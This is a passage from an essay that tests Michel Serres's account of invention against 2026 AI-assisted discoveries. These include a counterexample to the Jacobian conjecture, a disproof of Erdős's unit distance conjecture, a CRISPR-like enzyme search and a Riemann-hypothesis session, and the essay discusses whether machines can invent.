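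The distinction Serres drew for Polizzi in 2016 between information and understood knowledge rules out the gibberish, since there is nothing in it to understand. But it doesn't rule out the false sentence about the square root of 2, which anyone can understand and few people have written before. Only the proof rules out that sentence, and a proof is a form of checking, which Serres thought creates nothing.

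Understanding also differs from invention. When the teacher in Serres's example succeeds, the two learners know some quantum physics, but they haven't invented it. Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900, had no such teacher. He was uneasy for years about what his idea meant, and much of the understanding came only after the invention. Serres's distinction is a good account of learning, but it does little to answer the objection about invention.

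### Procedures, bodies and nature

Serres's dislike of method is hard to reconcile with his love of algorithms. An algorithm is a clear example of a method, and it is useful because it repeats the same steps and gets the same result from the same input. His remarks about repetition and servitude, the line about not copying, and the Italian subtitle all support the reading that invention is opposed to algorithms.

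In *L'Hermaphrodite*, however, Serres clearly associates algorithms with novelty. In a passage Watkin quotes, he complains that Greek deduction excludes whatever doesn't fit its axioms, and that the biblical tradition finds nothing new under the sun. He prefers algorithms because they are "more supple" and work by combining things. Elsewhere he recalls that the old French verb *procéder* meant to walk one step at a time, so a procedure advances in the same way as the lame left-hander. On this reading, he rejects only Descartes's kind of method, which chooses a direction before setting out. A procedure can be adapted to each case as it comes, as the helmsman adapts his steering. But Serres's attack on repetition is more general, and he doesn't exempt procedures from it.

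He was also ambivalent about who or what can invent. In *Variations sur le corps* (1999) he writes that in any activity the body remains the medium of intuition, memory, knowledge, work "and above all invention". He said his gym teachers had taught him to think. The limp, the left hand and the high jump belong to this side of his work and suggest that invention needs a body that can lose its balance.

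Yet the body is only one of several sources of invention in *Le Gaucher boiteux*. Serres also counts species as inventions (p. 15) and describes figures of thought as emerging from the whole universe (p. 178). In an essay that a Peruvian university journal published in Spanish, he defines nature as the sum of all the branchings in the Great Story and the human as a limited subset of them, so most branchings are not human.

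The two positions are compatible if the sentence about the body applies only to people. It addresses the reader as "you" and may mean only that human beings invent with their bodies. If Serres meant it more generally, it conflicts with the later book. A new species arises among living bodies, but the formation of the Earth, which is also an episode in the Great Story, involved none.

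## Machine discoveries as a test of the book's account of invention

Serres welcomed computers more warmly than most philosophers of his generation. In June 2018, a year before he died, he spoke to Abiteboul and Dowek (2018) for *Les mutations du cognitif*, an interview in the bulletin of the French computing society. He told them that writing and printing had moved memory outside the head and that computing continued the movement. He said imagination was changing too, but left open whether people with so many ready-made pictures were losing the power to form their own or finding a new relation to images. On reasoning, he said that some software solves problems that are beyond us.

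He said that the next challenge for computing was knowledge, and that nobody had yet built the bridge from information to knowledge. He had earlier left that work to teachers, but here he presumably thought computers might one day do it, or at least help.

### What he thought was left for people

Serres had a theory, which he called exo-Darwinism, that when a tool takes over something people used to do, the loss makes room for a gain. *Exo-Darwinisme Numérique* (2007), a post on Olivier Ezratty's blog Opinions Libres, summarises the theory from a lecture Serres gave at the École Polytechnique in 2005. When our ancestors stood up, their hands took over grasping from their mouths, which became free to speak. When printing arrived, readers lost much of their memory but became better at absorbing and connecting what they read.

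In December 2007, Serres gave the closing talk at the Lille forum marking the fortieth anniversary of Inria, France's national computing research institute. According to ERCIM News, he spoke about the cultural and cognitive revolution. Ledru (2008), in *Retour sur le forum des 40 ans de l'INRIA*, recalls that he won the audience over by arguing from earlier revolutions.

*Petite Poucette* contains Serres's clearest statement of what remains for people to do. He compares the girl with the smartphone to Saint Denis, the first bishop of Paris, who is said to have picked up his severed head and walked away with it. She carries her head in her hands because the device holds what earlier students had to memorise. In a passage that Sebastian Olma quotes in an essay for the Institute of Network Cultures, Serres says that she still has "renewed and living intuition" and "the pure pleasure of invention"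 on her shoulders.

The story of the hands and the mouth makes it plausible that losing one function can make room for another, but it doesn't show that we will keep the new one. Serres already counted reasoning among the faculties that computers were changing, and exo-Darwinism doesn't rule out invention moving outside the head, as memory did.

Olma also finds in *Petite Poucette* a mixture of euphoria about technology and ignorance of it. Serres advises universities to learn from Boucicaut, the founder of the Bon Marché department store and the model for a shopkeeper in Zola's novel *Au Bonheur des Dames*. The shopkeeper scrambles his orderly departments so that customers who come for silk run into vegetables, and sales soar. Olma grants that such accidents matter in science, but he doubts that universities should become more like shopping centres. He prefers the novel's heroine, a saleswoman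 who understands the new store very well and resists its appeal.

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who also spoke at the Inria forum, argues in Ars Industrialis' *Anamnesis and Hypomnesis* that people lose knowledge when they entrust their memory to devices. Ezratty liked the 2005 lecture but objected that Serres never mentioned the people each new technology leaves behind.

Serres was less naively optimistic than this suggests. In a 2011 text of *Petite Poucette* that the Académie de Guadeloupe put online for teachers, he accuses adults of destroying children's attention by cutting images to seven seconds and the time for answering a question to fifteen. He is criticising the media and advertising there, so the passage is only a partial answer to critics of his views on computers. The 2018 interview with Abiteboul and Dowek is a better one. He told them that rumours and false news online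 were a serious problem, that all progress has drawbacks, and that computing would probably destroy many more jobs than it created. He said that work would be rare in perhaps fifty years, and that the greatest philosopher of the century would be whoever imagined how such a society could live. He still had little to say about who would be harmed in the meantime.

Stiegler's objection is the most relevant to invention. Serres himself says that an inventor must learn a format before leaving it. Fosbury had learned the scissors jump by doing it, and it isn't obvious that anyone can depart from a format she has only on a device she carries.

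Scholars have since applied Serres to artificial intelligence. In 2021 the psychologist Ian Tucker, in *(Re)thinking Body-Technology Relations with Michel Serres*, discussed a play that a Prague theatre and mathematicians at Charles University produced with the language model GPT-2. The model wrote passable dialogue for two characters at a time but little plot, and a good deal of sex and violence, which Tucker traces to the background noise of the internet. He thinks Serres would have cared less about the play's quality than about what new experience might come from connecting theatre with computing. This is faithful to Serres's love of unlikely connections, but it is a very weak test of invention, since any untried pairing is new. Mathematics is a stricter test because a new result must also be correct.

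### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's language model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point of a space to a point using formulas that involve only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is polynomial, and subtracting x² from the second coordinate reverses it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Where it isn't zero, points very close together always land in different places. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. It could not have one if points far apart landed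 in the same place. A spiral ramp in a car park illustrates the problem. Two cars close together on the ramp are above different spots on the ground, but cars on three different floors can be above the same spot.

Alpöge's map on three-dimensional space has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking the three points by hand takes a few minutes. Finding the map was much harder, as Terence Tao explained on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, while the determinant of a map of this degree could have about 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must vanish. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

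Someone had confirmed the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently in another system, Isabelle. They also verified that the conjecture fails in every dimension above three, since one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remained open.

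Keller had posed the question, and Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested it to Alpöge. Alpöge's own contribution is less clear. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki warned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt. Alpöge had not published the prompts when the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote about the result that week in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

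In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Mathew says that AI models supply the "how" without the "why", and that it would be nice to be able to tell a story. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) quotes a harsher comment from Andrew Blumberg of Columbia, who compares the result to a tablet from Moses that announces only that cancer can be cured.

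The story followed almost at once. In Tao's version, one multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three such pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. But if the cubic changes very slightly, its roots move only slightly, so anyone who knew which root belonged to the linear factor can still identify it. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not overall, as a counterexample requires. The problem must then be reduced to three dimensions so that the pairs form an ordinary three-dimensional space. A particular kind of slice does this, though Tao admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why.

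A. Gallagher went further, publishing an infinite family of counterexamples the day after Alpöge's post. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao 2026) works out maps in three, four and five dimensions, and its construction can send as many points as one likes to the same point. Gao credits Fable with help on the proofs and the writing, but not with the main idea. Blumberg's comparison was fair to the original post, but it doesn't fit what mathematicians learned from the post within weeks. Their understanding came after the result, as Planck's came only after he had introduced his quantum.

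The map obeys every rule of algebra, but it could still have left the format, just as Fosbury did while obeying every rule of the high jump. The best evidence comes from Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985. After a former student sent him the map, he set out to see how someone could have found it without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he explains that a polynomial that factors can never be a component of an invertible map, so a map with a constant non-zero determinant is a counterexample if one of its components factors.

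The simplest candidate for such a component is x + x²y, or x(1 + xy). A theorem from 1955 excludes it in two dimensions, and van den Essen at first assumed that extending it to three was too much to hope for. He tried x + x²y + x³z instead, made what he calls the simplest and most likely choice at every later step, and solved for the coefficients one group at a time. This gave him essentially Alpöge's map. He then noticed that x + x²y, which he had passed over, also works in three dimensions.

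The reconstruction benefits from hindsight. Another former student had already pointed out to him that one component of Alpöge's map factors, and simple choices look more sensible to someone who knows that they work. Still, the reconstruction needs very little that a specialist didn't have decades ago. The obstacle was largely a sense of what was worth trying, which Serres would call a format. By this standard the counterexample is an invention. Fable may have departed from the pattern deliberately, or searched so widely that it went past it, but Serres never says that an inventor must know which format he is leaving.

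### Unit distances and an enzyme system

Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. With a spacing of one fifth of a unit it has 268, because the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 now supplies diagonal pairs as well. Erdős used grids of this kind and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any positive ε, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model proved that for some fixed ε, the number of pairs can reach at least n^(1+ε) for arbitrarily large n. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

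Again a person had chosen the question long before, but the novelty was different. Lee describes the Jacobian counterexample as a simple object in an enormous space of possibilities, whereas the unit distance proof joined ideas from separate areas of mathematics. Joining separate areas is closer to what Serres recommended. As the CCCB notes, he had long sought a passage between the exact and the human sciences, and he regarded the borders between disciplines as formats that a thinker ought to cross. The OpenAI model crossed only borders within mathematics, but its proof has as good a claim as the Jacobian map to have left a format, and perhaps a better one.

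The third discovery is harder to judge. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports that he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) includes the company's statement that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists cannot see them.

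Serres opposed invention to copying, so whether this discovery counts as invention depends on the history of the search and can't be determined from the enzymes alone. Two teams can find the same thing independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with the calculus. If people at Anthropic steered the agents towards a promising family of genes, then they made at least part of the departure. A proof checker can't settle these questions. By early October nobody knew what the system does, so in Serres's vocabulary the discovery was still mostly information that had yet to be turned into knowledge.

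On the wider reading of invention, any branching in nature counts. Serres treats species as inventions, and by the same reasoning the organisms that carry the enzyme system invented it, long before anyone searched a database. The search would then be a second, smaller branching, in the history of biology.

All three discoveries count as inventions on this reading, since each sent research in a new direction. But that standard is rather easy to meet. Lightning striking a laboratory would also change the course of research there, and few people would call lightning an inventor. The reading allows that computers can invent, but it doesn't explain why the Jacobian map deserves more admiration than an accident that redirects research.

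If invention requires a body, none of the three is an invention by a machine. Serres's *Les Cinq sens* strengthens this exclusion. He wrote there that words "fill our flesh and anaesthetise", and Tucker explains that Serres looked to the senses for a novelty that could get through the covering of language. A model that has learned mostly from text would be one of the least likely places to find it. Oddly, this means that van den Essen's polynomials would have been an invention if he had found them with a pencil in 2010, but the same polynomials from Fable are not. One could say instead that Alpöge was the inventor and Fable his instrument, but nobody has suggested that having a body helped him. Serres's remarks about gymnastics and intuition are more plausible as an account of how people get ideas than as a condition that anything new must meet.

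### Who chooses the question

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a different reason for thinking people still have a role in discovery. He told Roytburg that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask, and that machines are "abysmal" at this because their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He added that mathematicians name their great problems after the people who posed them, not those who settled them.

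Keller, Erdős and Mathew all fit this description. But Serres didn't use "invention" to mean choosing the question. Coaches had been asking for decades how to get over a high bar, and Fosbury found a new answer. If only those who pose questions invent, then neither Fosbury nor any mathematician who proved somebody else's conjecture invented anything.

People don't choose everything that comes after the question, either. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the outcome. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Researchers usually regard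 picking the next experiment as a matter of taste, so this result counts against the view that such taste will stay human. It doesn't refute Buzzard, since Jaffe and Sherburn set the eight problems themselves.

Anthropic describes a case that comes nearer to doing so. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open, and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. It then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half, which ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks, while he mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

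In those two sessions, Claude found a new lower bound that Sumner hadn't asked for, though it did not prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, subagents then looked for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, and proved it again from scratch. Claude proposed writing it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it, and Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work. Sumner's choice of problem took little taste, since the hypothesis is one of the most famous questions in mathematics, while Claude settled on the smaller question that it could answer. This resembles the accident that Serres admired in the department store, where a customer comes in for silk and leaves with vegetables, except that Claude's subagents also checked whether the find was new.
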